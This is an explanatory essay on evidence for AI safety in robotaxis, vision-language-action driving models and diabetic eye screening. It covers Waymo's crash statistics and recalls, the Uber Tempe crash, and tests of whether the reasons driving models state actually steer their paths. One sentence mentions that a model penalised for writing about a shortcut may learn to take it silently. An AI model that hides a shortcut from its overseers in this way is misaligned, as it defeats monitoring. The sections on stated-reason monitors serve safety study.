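Most of the work in comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers goes into estimating the human crash rate. Waymo's researchers start with crashes reported to the police in the counties where Waymo operates, and count the cars involved rather than the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi usually hits somebody else's car rather than another robotaxi, so dividing human crashes by total miles would make people look about twice as safe as they are.

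The next step corrects for injury crashes that the police never hear about, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of all injury crashes. Every 68 reported crashes therefore count as 100. Some correction is fair because Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would be noticeably smaller, at about 74%.

Finally, the researchers give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. If people in a city have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 in the centre, and do three quarters of their driving in the suburbs, their average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with 5. The researchers couldn't make a similar adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. They left freeways out of the human figures because Waymo had driven too little on them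 for a comparison.

Waymo sells rides, so it has an interest in the result, and its researchers chose which outcomes to measure and which corrections to apply. However, journals have reviewed the methods, and Waymo publishes its list of crashes so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has also done an outside study. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles.

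The two studies agree that the robotaxis crash less, but they disagree about where the difference is largest. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's reductions as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's reductions in injury crashes for the same cities are 71%, 65% and 90%. The studies presumably count different sets of crashes. Waymo's rate for human drivers is also much higher in San Francisco, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, than in Phoenix, at 1.95, and the weighting by district may be part of the reason. The choice of comparison probably affects the results a great deal, since San Francisco has the largest reduction in one study and the smallest in the other.

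### Many versions and a few cities

In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote the 1993 argument about software testing, agreed with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but pointed out that their calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Both have changed at Waymo. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a similar objection in an interview for Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. He said that the cars and software may now differ from those that drove many of the miles in the company's figures.

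Waymo pools crash data from all versions of its software because splitting the data would leave too few crashes for each version. This shortage matters more for serious crashes than for injury crashes. At Waymo's average rate, a version driven for 30 million miles would have about 20 injury crashes. If a new version doubled that rate, it would have about 40, and the engineers would notice. Over the same distance, the expected number of serious crashes is only a third, so even if the new version doubled that rate too, there would be an even chance of seeing none.

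For a new version, Waymo relies on its safety case and pre-release tests. It presents the crash record as a later check on whether that process works. This is sensible, but a process that has approved 20 good versions could still approve a bad one.

Nearly 90% of the miles come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and none of the cities in the record gets much snow. Atlanta had contributed only 8.6 million miles. Waymo's table shows 100% fewer serious crashes there than expected for human drivers, but the expected number was only about two. An average group of drivers would have none about one time in seven by luck alone. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, put the number of cities with a Waymo service at 15 by November, so most of them had even less data than Atlanta.

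### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) call the effect of rare dangerous events on training and testing the "curse of rarity". In training, nearly all the examples come from uneventful driving and contain almost no information about avoiding a crash. In testing, if a crash happens with probability p per drive, n drives produce about np crashes, and the estimate of p is typically off by a fraction 1/√(np). To get within 10%, engineers need about 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million drives if one drive in a million ends in a crash.

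A simulator can make the dangerous events more common. To correct for this, the software gives each crash a weight, the probability of those events in real traffic divided by their probability in the simulator:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) · Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, xᵢ is what the surrounding traffic did, and p and q are the probabilities of that behaviour on the road and in the simulator. This method, called importance sampling, gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is correct on average, because an event that happens a thousand times more often in the simulator than on the road counts for a thousandth as much.

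For example, another car might cut in dangerously on one real drive in 10,000, and the software under test might fail to avoid a crash in one out of 100 such cases. The true crash rate is then one in a million. In 10,000 ordinary simulated drives, the engineers would expect one cut-in and almost certainly see no crash. If they make a car cut in on half of the simulated drives, they get 5,000 cut-ins and about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need 50 million drives to produce the same 50 crashes.

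The method depends on knowing which events are dangerous. If the software also has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing when nobody cuts in, the true rate is about two in a million. But only 5,000 of the accelerated drives have no cut-in, so the chance of seeing this second fault in them is about one in 200. Engineers who run the test once would nearly always get an answer of about one in a million, half the true rate, although the average over thousands of repetitions would still be correct.

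In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to choose which dangerous manoeuvres the cars around a test vehicle should make, and when. They began with records of ordinary driving, removed the uneventful moments and joined up the critical ones, so that the network trained only on moments that could affect a crash. They then drove a real automated car around test tracks among cars simulated in its software. They could estimate its crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than by driving it in ordinary traffic.

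Some of the same researchers later built *TeraSim* (2025), an open-source traffic simulator that can also generate stationary hazards. It is meant to estimate crash rates and to find failures that nobody had thought to list. That is closer to the problem of an improvised closure, but the weighting still requires a value for p. Engineers can use traffic recordings to estimate how often people cut in, but they have to guess how common an unrecorded closure layout is and what it looks like. If the simulator never generates that layout, q is zero and no weight can correct for its absence.

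Waymo has also tested its software on real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, reconstructed in simulation from records. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are good results on human mistakes, but human crashes are unlikely to reveal mistakes that only the software makes. Waymo's cars repeatedly made one such mistake in 2026.

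### Into the construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. Its recall filing from the following summer, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

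Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software on 16 June. It started returning to freeways on 25 June. The filing attributes the defect to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It doesn't give the number of entries due to each cause, although the repair depends on the cause. More labelled pictures of closures might help a network that can't recognise them, but a car that recognises the closure and enters anyway needs its priorities changed.

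The new software was supposed to improve both, and to slow the car down whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff help more. Because the lanes and times of planned closures are already known, a good list could identify them without a camera, but it wouldn't help with closures that workers or police set up on the spot.

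These changes were not enough. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, uses the later recall documents to report eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Sataua dates this to 5 November, but Rivers's account points to the 9th. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

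On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A department spokesperson, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

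*Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported the two recalls on 21 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. For now, Waymo is addressing the closed-lane problem by keeping its cars off freeways, which shrinks their operating domain to exclude the problem. One of the recalls still had no remedy on 30 November.

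### What the 82% leaves out

The reduction in injury crashes was measured on surface streets. Waymo's freeway service is a different operating domain, so the reduction is not evidence of its safety.

Including freeways would not have helped much here, because the table counts only crashes. Waymo says that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have been counted. Even if ten of them had injured road workers and counted in the comparison, Waymo's total would have risen from 183 to 193, and the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

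The average is still strong evidence about injury crashes overall. If people had driven those 271 million miles, they would probably have been in hundreds more injury crashes. A regulator who took the cars off city streets because of the freeway incidents might well have made those streets more dangerous. California's restriction leaves the city service running, which seems right given these figures.

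Construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways, as TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* points out, so blaming the closures on the curse of rarity would be too generous to Waymo. These zones are rare in Waymo's records mainly because the company has little freeway experience with passengers. It could collect many more examples without waiting for events as rare as fatal crashes, although people would have to label them.

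Cars in a fleet also share mistakes in a way that human drivers usually don't. When one tired driver misses a closure sign, the next driver will probably see it. Seven Waymo cars, all running the same kind of software, drove into Bay Area construction lanes on the same day. Statistically, the 13 entries in the spring are closer to three independent trials, one for each date, than to 13.

California will lift the restriction when Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. The number of times cars enter closures can't show this by itself, because it also depends on how many closures they encounter. The recall filing of 2 July omits the number of closures the cars had handled correctly until then, so outsiders can't use it to calculate the failure rate before the first repair or tell whether the repair reduced it. By the 3/p rule, showing that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000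 would take about 3,000 different closures without a mistake. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can stop a car before it reaches the cones. Each time a specialist does this, the engineers will have to work out whether the car would have entered the closure.

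## Driving systems and the reasons for their actions

To fix a driving mistake, engineers have to know which part of the software caused it. Waymo's recall filing left open whether its cars had failed to recognise construction zones or had prioritised something else. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, investigators could answer that kind of question in detail.

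### The last six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the car's recorded data to work out what its software did as the car approached her at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Car's response |
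|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8–2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and along the left lane by turns | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
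| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The wrong classifications did much of their harm because the part of the software that predicted paths discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Suppose an object is 6 metres to the left of the car's lane, then 4.6 metres a second later, then 3.2 metres a second after that. From these positions, a program can calculate that the object is moving towards the lane at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in a little over two seconds, but from the last position alone it can't determine whether the object is moving.

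When the software kept a classification long enough to build up a new history, its prediction was wrong for a different reason. It assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, so it predicted that Herzberg would pass to the left of the car. It assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. If it had steadily classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her motion that she would cross.

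The software placed the pedestrian in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over in such an emergency but got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid her within the system's braking limits, and the design didn't allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

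The effect of the delay also depends on the software's limit on how quickly braking could build up. If the brakes had gone straight to the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared at 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit at about 18 mph, by simple arithmetic. With the limit on build-up, it would still have been doing about 35 mph. If it had started braking 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet away, it could have stopped in time within both limits.

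### What the log could and couldn't explain

Uber's software had separate modules for detecting and classifying objects, predicting their paths, and planning the car's motion. Each module passed on a result people can understand, such as "bicycle" or "standing still", and the car logged it. Nobody can tell from this log why the classifier took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. But investigators could still find the rules that discarded the history and delayed the braking, because people had written them and the log recorded when each took effect.

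Uber could also fix both problems without understanding the classifier. It changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence about other crossings, because the result comes from Uber itself and concerns a crash it had just changed the software to handle.

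The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The finding doesn't mention the classifier. The operator was the system's fallback, and the board blamed Uber for doing too little to keep that fallback working. People tend to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, and Uber had no adequate measures against this. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests without fully replacing it.

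The board traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing as a factor, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Better explanations from the software would not have addressed any of these problems.

### From camera images to a path

Many newer systems replace separate modules with an end-to-end model, which uses neural networks trained together to turn camera images and the car's recent motion into a path. This removes the kind of hand-written boundary at which Uber's software lost Herzberg's history. It also makes labels plentiful, because the car records the path its human driver took, which serves as the correct answer. However, an end-to-end model doesn't produce a readable log. If one had been driving in Tempe, investigators would have had the images and the planned path, but no intermediate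 entries such as "bicycle" or "standing still".

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are meant to restore some of that information by writing out a reason for each action. SimLingo, a research model from 2025, drives in a simulator, comments on what it is doing and accepts instructions in ordinary language. Nvidia built a larger model for real roads and described it in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It works in four steps:

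1. A vision encoder divides each camera picture into small squares and converts them into tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process. A picture of 448 × 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. A language model takes in these tokens and the car's recent motion, and writes a short reason, such as "stop because a cyclist is crossing".
3. A smaller network, the action expert, produces 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second.
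4. Ordinary equations of motion turn these numbers into positions on the road.

The action expert starts from random numbers a and improves them in ten rounds:

new a = a + 0.1 · v(a, images, reason)

Here v is the network's estimate of the direction in which a should change. In training, the correct v is the human driver's value minus the random starting value. If the driver braked at −2 metres per second squared and the random starting value was 1, the correct v is −3, and ten steps, each adding 0.1v, take a from 1 to −2.

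The action expert uses the stated reason, but it can also use the images. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how every layer of the action expert can access everything the language model has stored for both the images and the sentence giving the reason. The design therefore does not force the path to depend on that reason.

### Somebody has to label the reasons

A recording of a drive contains the path but not the driver's reason for taking it, so Nvidia had to add reasons afterwards to train the model to write them. Its labellers work from a moment about half a second before the driver changes what the car is doing. They first see only the two seconds before that moment and list what might matter, such as a red light or a stopped car. Then they see the next six seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list and write a sentence connecting the two. If they saw the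 whole clip at once, they might cite a pedestrian who stepped out after the driver had already braked.

Nvidia had about 80,000 hours of driving data and 700,000 clips labelled with reasons for the vehicle's actions. Even if each clip lasted 20 seconds, the labelled clips would cover less than 5% of the driving. AI models such as GPT-5 can write most of the labels, but Nvidia considers it essential that people check about 10% of them. If each check took five minutes, checking those 70,000 clips would take nearly 6,000 hours.

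GPT-5 also helped to mark the quality of the automatic labels, and its marks agreed with people's 92% of the time. That is reassuring, but a model that tends to pick plausible causes over real ones could make the same mistake when labelling and when marking. Such mistakes can be common. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 identify which objects in 3,189 street scenes were influencing the car, and people then had to correct 46% of the scenes. The most common error was naming something that had no effect on the car.

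Even careful human labellers are guessing at another person's reason, and usually nobody can check the guess. If a patch of sand is mislabelled, a wheel will eventually sink and reveal the error, but a driver who slowed for a cyclist may leave the same recording as one who slowed for the bend behind the cyclist.

### Changing the reason and measuring the path

In the last stage of training, Nvidia rewarded the model when the manoeuvre it described matched the path it planned. The company reported that this stage raised consistency by 37%. But a match doesn't show that the reason influenced the path, because a model could derive both separately from the same input, such as a red light. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, therefore calls for tests that change one thing and check whether the action changes accordingly.

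Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran such tests on four models. They kept the images fixed, edited the model's stated reason and let it plan a new path. Any edit might disturb the path a little, even one that leaves the meaning alone, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect = distance(path after edit, original path) − distance(path after paraphrase, original path)

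The distance between two paths is the average gap between their corresponding points. If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.3 metres, the change of meaning accounts for the remaining 0.6 metres. The cameras were also blanked out for comparison.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
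| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.11 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.04 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 0.60 m | 3.28 m |

(The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes.)

AutoVLA's path depends more on whether there is any text than on what the text means. Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its stated reason changes the path no more than paraphrasing it does, so the model evidently doesn't need the reason to plan its usual path. But replacing the reason with a false one moves the path by over half a metre.

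Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs. When AutoVLA's reason mentioned a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one data set. For Alpamayo 1.5, the figure was 71 of 155, no better than chance. This comparison probably understates how often Alpamayo's path matches its reasons, because it uses only the side on which the path ends. A car that moves slightly to the right within its lane on a left-hand bend still counts as going left. AutoVLA's score is also less impressive than it looks, since the other experiment found that its path hardly depends on the meaning of its reasons.

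In a further test, they erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, but the new path didn't always match the new reason.

### A false reason can cause a crash

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber AV Labs (2026) replaced the reasons three models generated for their actions in a driving simulator. They first put each model's own reason back in, which changed nothing, so the method itself didn't disturb the driving.

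Inserting a text that had accompanied braking at every step of another drive shortened ORION's planned path in 81.9% of steps. The same words in random order did so in 81.4%, and the word "depicts" repeated did so in 90.4%, with nearly twice the effect. The text therefore influences ORION's path, but apparently not through its meaning. Yet ORION's stated intentions agreed with its changes of speed better than Alpamayo's did, so an engineer who looked only at agreement would have trusted the wrong model's explanations.

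Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted reasons. On an empty road, a false report of a stopped car left it 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. The researchers then placed a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted the false reason that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the false reason. It crashed in three of four trials when the pedestrian was in the middle of the road, and never when a stopped car blocked the lane. Obvious obstacles in the images seem to override the text.

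Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo's reasons strong, while Manalu and colleagues call it weak. Part of the difference comes from the standard of comparison, because a sentence could change the path a great deal and still change it less than blanking every camera does. The simulator also contributes, because Alpamayo learned from real roads and Nguyen and colleagues expect that unfamiliar artificial images made it rely more on the text. Their figures are therefore upper limits. Both groups found a much larger response to meaning in Alpamayo 1.5 than in the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which lacks the training stage that rewards consistency. That stage probably helped, although version 1.5 also had more training data and a better language model.

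When a driving system's stated reasons influence its actions, they explain those actions better, but errors in them are more dangerous. On one suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while giving reasons that included speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers inserted an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. ORION's text has less influence on its driving, so an invented animal would matter less, but an investigator would learn little from the text after a crash.

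Penalising a model during training for writing about a shortcut can make matters worse, because the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

### Accurate paths and poor answers

Accurate driving isn't evidence that a system understands causes well. Chembu and colleagues used their corrected scenes to write 7,285 questions about what was affecting a car and what would happen if something changed. When a car drives through a green light, for example, the light matters, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked van doesn't matter.

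The best of 13 models scored 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, although its predicted paths were the fourth most accurate. The general-purpose model it is based on scored about 34 points higher, so learning to drive may have damaged Alpamayo's ability to answer. SimLingo scored 34%, but it was built for a simulator and the pictures came from real streets. A score below chance doesn't necessarily mean that a model systematically misidentifies causes, because answers in the wrong format counted as wrong. Across all the models, scores had almost no correlation with errors in the predicted path (−0.1), but with so few models, a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed.

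### Using the reason as a check

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, propose a runtime monitor that compares a driving system's stated reason with its path and raises an alarm if the two don't match. This works even if the stated reason isn't the real one. The reason serves as a small specification for one moment of driving, which is useful because nobody can write a full specification for driving in advance.

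However, the specification is often wrong. In 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, people judged a third of the reasons unreliable, usually because the reason cited something the images didn't support. Only 16 of the 42 reasons for lane changes were reliable. In 26 of the 100 outputs with reliable reasons, the path didn't match the reason. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign.

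The monitor uses another AI model to judge whether the path matches the described decision. When given only the path's coordinates, the model can mistake a car following a bend for one changing lanes. Yu and colleagues instead described the path relative to the lane. This raised the monitor's score, which combines missed mismatches and false alarms, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the model used. False alarms are still common, and the monitor can't catch a path that carries out a bad decision exactly as described. Engineers would also need many more than seven labelled examples to measure how often it misses a dangerous mismatch.

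### Looking inside the network

Engineers could also ignore the sentence and examine the network's internal features, the patterns of numbers that represent things such as a pedestrian or a bend. If they found a neuron (one of the network's computing units) that is active whenever a pedestrian is near, they could set its output to zero and see whether the car still slows down.

Some researchers already read such numbers in models that control robot arms. Yu and colleagues mention failure detectors that check a model's internal values for anything unusual, or use them to estimate the robot's progress on its task. These detectors can warn that something is going wrong, but the warning doesn't explain why the robot moved as it did.

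Chembu and colleagues interfered with driving models more crudely, by blocking access to some inputs and substituting contradictory reasons. Alpamayo 1.5 planned the same path whichever reason they gave it. This result conflicts with those of the two larger experiments, but they tested this on only one scene.

Recent work on language models is more encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

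Alpamayo contains a language model, so some of these results may apply to it. But they don't show that the neurons in a vision encoder or an action expert are as easy to interpret, or that engineers could find every neuron that contributes to a decision to brake. Anyone who did find a "pedestrian" neuron in a car's model would need labelled pictures of many kinds of pedestrian, including people pushing bicycles, to learn when the neuron fails to respond.

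### A safety case for SimLingo

A model that accepts instructions in ordinary language creates a hazard that Uber's test car didn't have. A passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is walking behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) suggests how engineers could build a safety case that addresses this hazard, using SimLingo as an example.

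The safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use when it drives in the CARLA simulator, its sensor is a camera, and other road users behave randomly. The claims below it are that SimLingo processes the camera's information properly, reaches its destination, comments on the driving, rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. Two reusable patterns divide the claims about instructions by situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing. Engineers keep dividing the claims until each is small enough to support with evidence.

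The pattern is a sensible way to identify the evidence a safety case needs, but it doesn't give a failure rate for any of the claims. By the 3/p rule, showing that SimLingo obeys fewer than one dangerous instruction in 1,000 in each of the analysis's nine driving situations would take about 27,000 independent trials in total, all without a mistake. A simulator can run the trials, but somebody must decide which instructions are dangerous in each one, because "turn left now" can be safe or deadly depending on the traffic.

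The top claim also covers only the simulator, so a safety case for real roads would need evidence from real cameras and traffic. Planned work includes ambiguous or hostile instructions, uncertainty and explainability.

The claim about commentary is only that SimLingo can comment on the current driving situation. This could be true even if the commentary had no influence on the driving, as was apparently the case with ORION. Before investigators could rely on such commentary after a crash, engineers would also have to claim that the car acts on the reasons it gives, and test this by changing those reasons and measuring the effect on its path.

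## Automated screening for diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, analyses four photographs of a patient's eyes and gives one of three results: more than mild diabetic retinopathy, no sign of more than mild disease, or pictures too poor to use. It gives no reasons for its result that a doctor could check. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image, the first such authorisation in any field of medicine.

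Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, caused by diabetes. It can cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR is designed to let staff at an ordinary doctor's practice do the screening during a routine visit.

### Separate detectors for each kind of damage

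IDx-DR uses several programs, rather than a single network, to get from photograph to diagnosis. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe an image-quality program that checks focus, exposure, colour and field of view, and shows the operator within seconds whether to retake the photograph. The diagnostic program then runs separate detectors for the signs that eye doctors look for, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits). Most of these detectors are neural networks, which the developers trained on over a million small patches of retinal images. Another learned program combines the detectors' outputs into one result.

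This makes the system partly interpretable. An engineer can check whether the haemorrhage detector responded to a real haemorrhage, but not how the network recognises one. As with the separate modules in Uber's test car, the design helps engineers investigate errors. IDx-DR raised more false alarms in people under 65, and Abràmoff and colleagues suspect that the shiny inner surface of a younger retina can pass for exudates. Engineers can test this by checking what the exudate detector responded to.

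### 198 patients with the disease

The trial that persuaded the FDA was prospective, meaning the researchers fixed the rules before collecting the data. Between January and July 2017, they enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for IDx-DR after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took a better set, in stereo and covering more than twice the area, along with a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. Three readers at an independent centre in Wisconsin, who did not know IDx-DR's results, graded the photographer's images by majority vote to provide the labels.

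The manufacturer paid for the trial, and Abràmoff had spent years developing the system. As a precaution against bias, an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it and to the results until the data were final.

The table covers the 852 people who received a complete grade from the reading centre.

| IDx-DR's result | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
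|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Pictures too poor | 10 | 23 |

Among patients with usable pictures, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with the disease, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without the disease, a specificity of 89.5%. The official figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that also corrects the specificity for the way the trial recruited people. IDx-DR could not use the pictures of another 33 people, about 4% of the total. Ten of them had the disease, so the system's sensitivity in practice depends on what a clinic does with such patients. If the clinic sends them all to a specialist, 183 of the 208 diseased patients get there, or 88%. If it sends none of them, the figure is 83%.

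The uncertainty in the sensitivity depends on the number of diseased patients, because the healthy ones can't show how often the system misses disease. With p as the measured sensitivity and n as the number of diseased patients, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ) = 1.96 × √( 0.874 × 0.126 / 198 ) ≈ 0.046

So the true sensitivity is probably between about 83% and 92%. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated almost the same interval, 81.8% to 91.2%.

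The trial's abstract describes the sensitivity as exceeding a target of 85%. The measured value did exceed it, but the confidence interval extends well below 85%. The formal test only had to show a sensitivity above 75% and a specificity above 77.5%, which it did comfortably. Showing a sensitivity above 85% with the same measured rate would have required about 750 patients with the disease, and so more than 3,000 participants. The researchers had to switch partway through to recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find even 198 patients with the disease.

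An almost identical system had reached 97% in the laboratory. Experts there had based their labels on the same flat photographs that the software received, so the labels also left out damage outside the frame. The reading centre in the trial could see that damage, so better labels presumably explain part of the ten-point drop. The rest may come from pictures taken by beginners and a less selected group of patients.

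The reading centre's photographs showed that 24 of the 25 patients IDx-DR missed had milder disease, and the other had sight-threatening swelling near the centre of the retina. IDx-DR flagged everyone at the more advanced grades of retinopathy, including all 16 people with the proliferative form, in which fragile new vessels grow. That is reassuring, but with only 16 such patients, the true miss rate for the proliferative form could still be as high as 17%. For comparison, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard.

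### Poor light in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses used to photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away to be read, which could take ten weeks. Google built a neural network that could read them in ten minutes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them.

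According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It had learned from high-quality scans, while the nurses often worked in poor light and screened dozens of patients an hour. Anyone with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated the nurses when the image looked healthy to them, and some wasted time retaking or editing it. The clinic also had to send each image to a remote computer over its internet connection. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

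Rejecting a doubtful image and referring the patient to a specialist is a sensible precaution, but the trip costs a day's wages, and some patients may not go. During the study, the team changed the process by having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, so that only those who needed an appointment had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

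The network was accurate. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. It detected 91.4% of the sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every image as a precaution, and its specificity was nearly the same as theirs. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the trouble that the nurses described.

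### Newer results from Germany, India and England

IDx-DR had a similar problem at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* that only 63.4% of 875 patients got a result. Staff could not take a full set of pictures for 10.5%, and the software rejected the pictures of another 26.1%.

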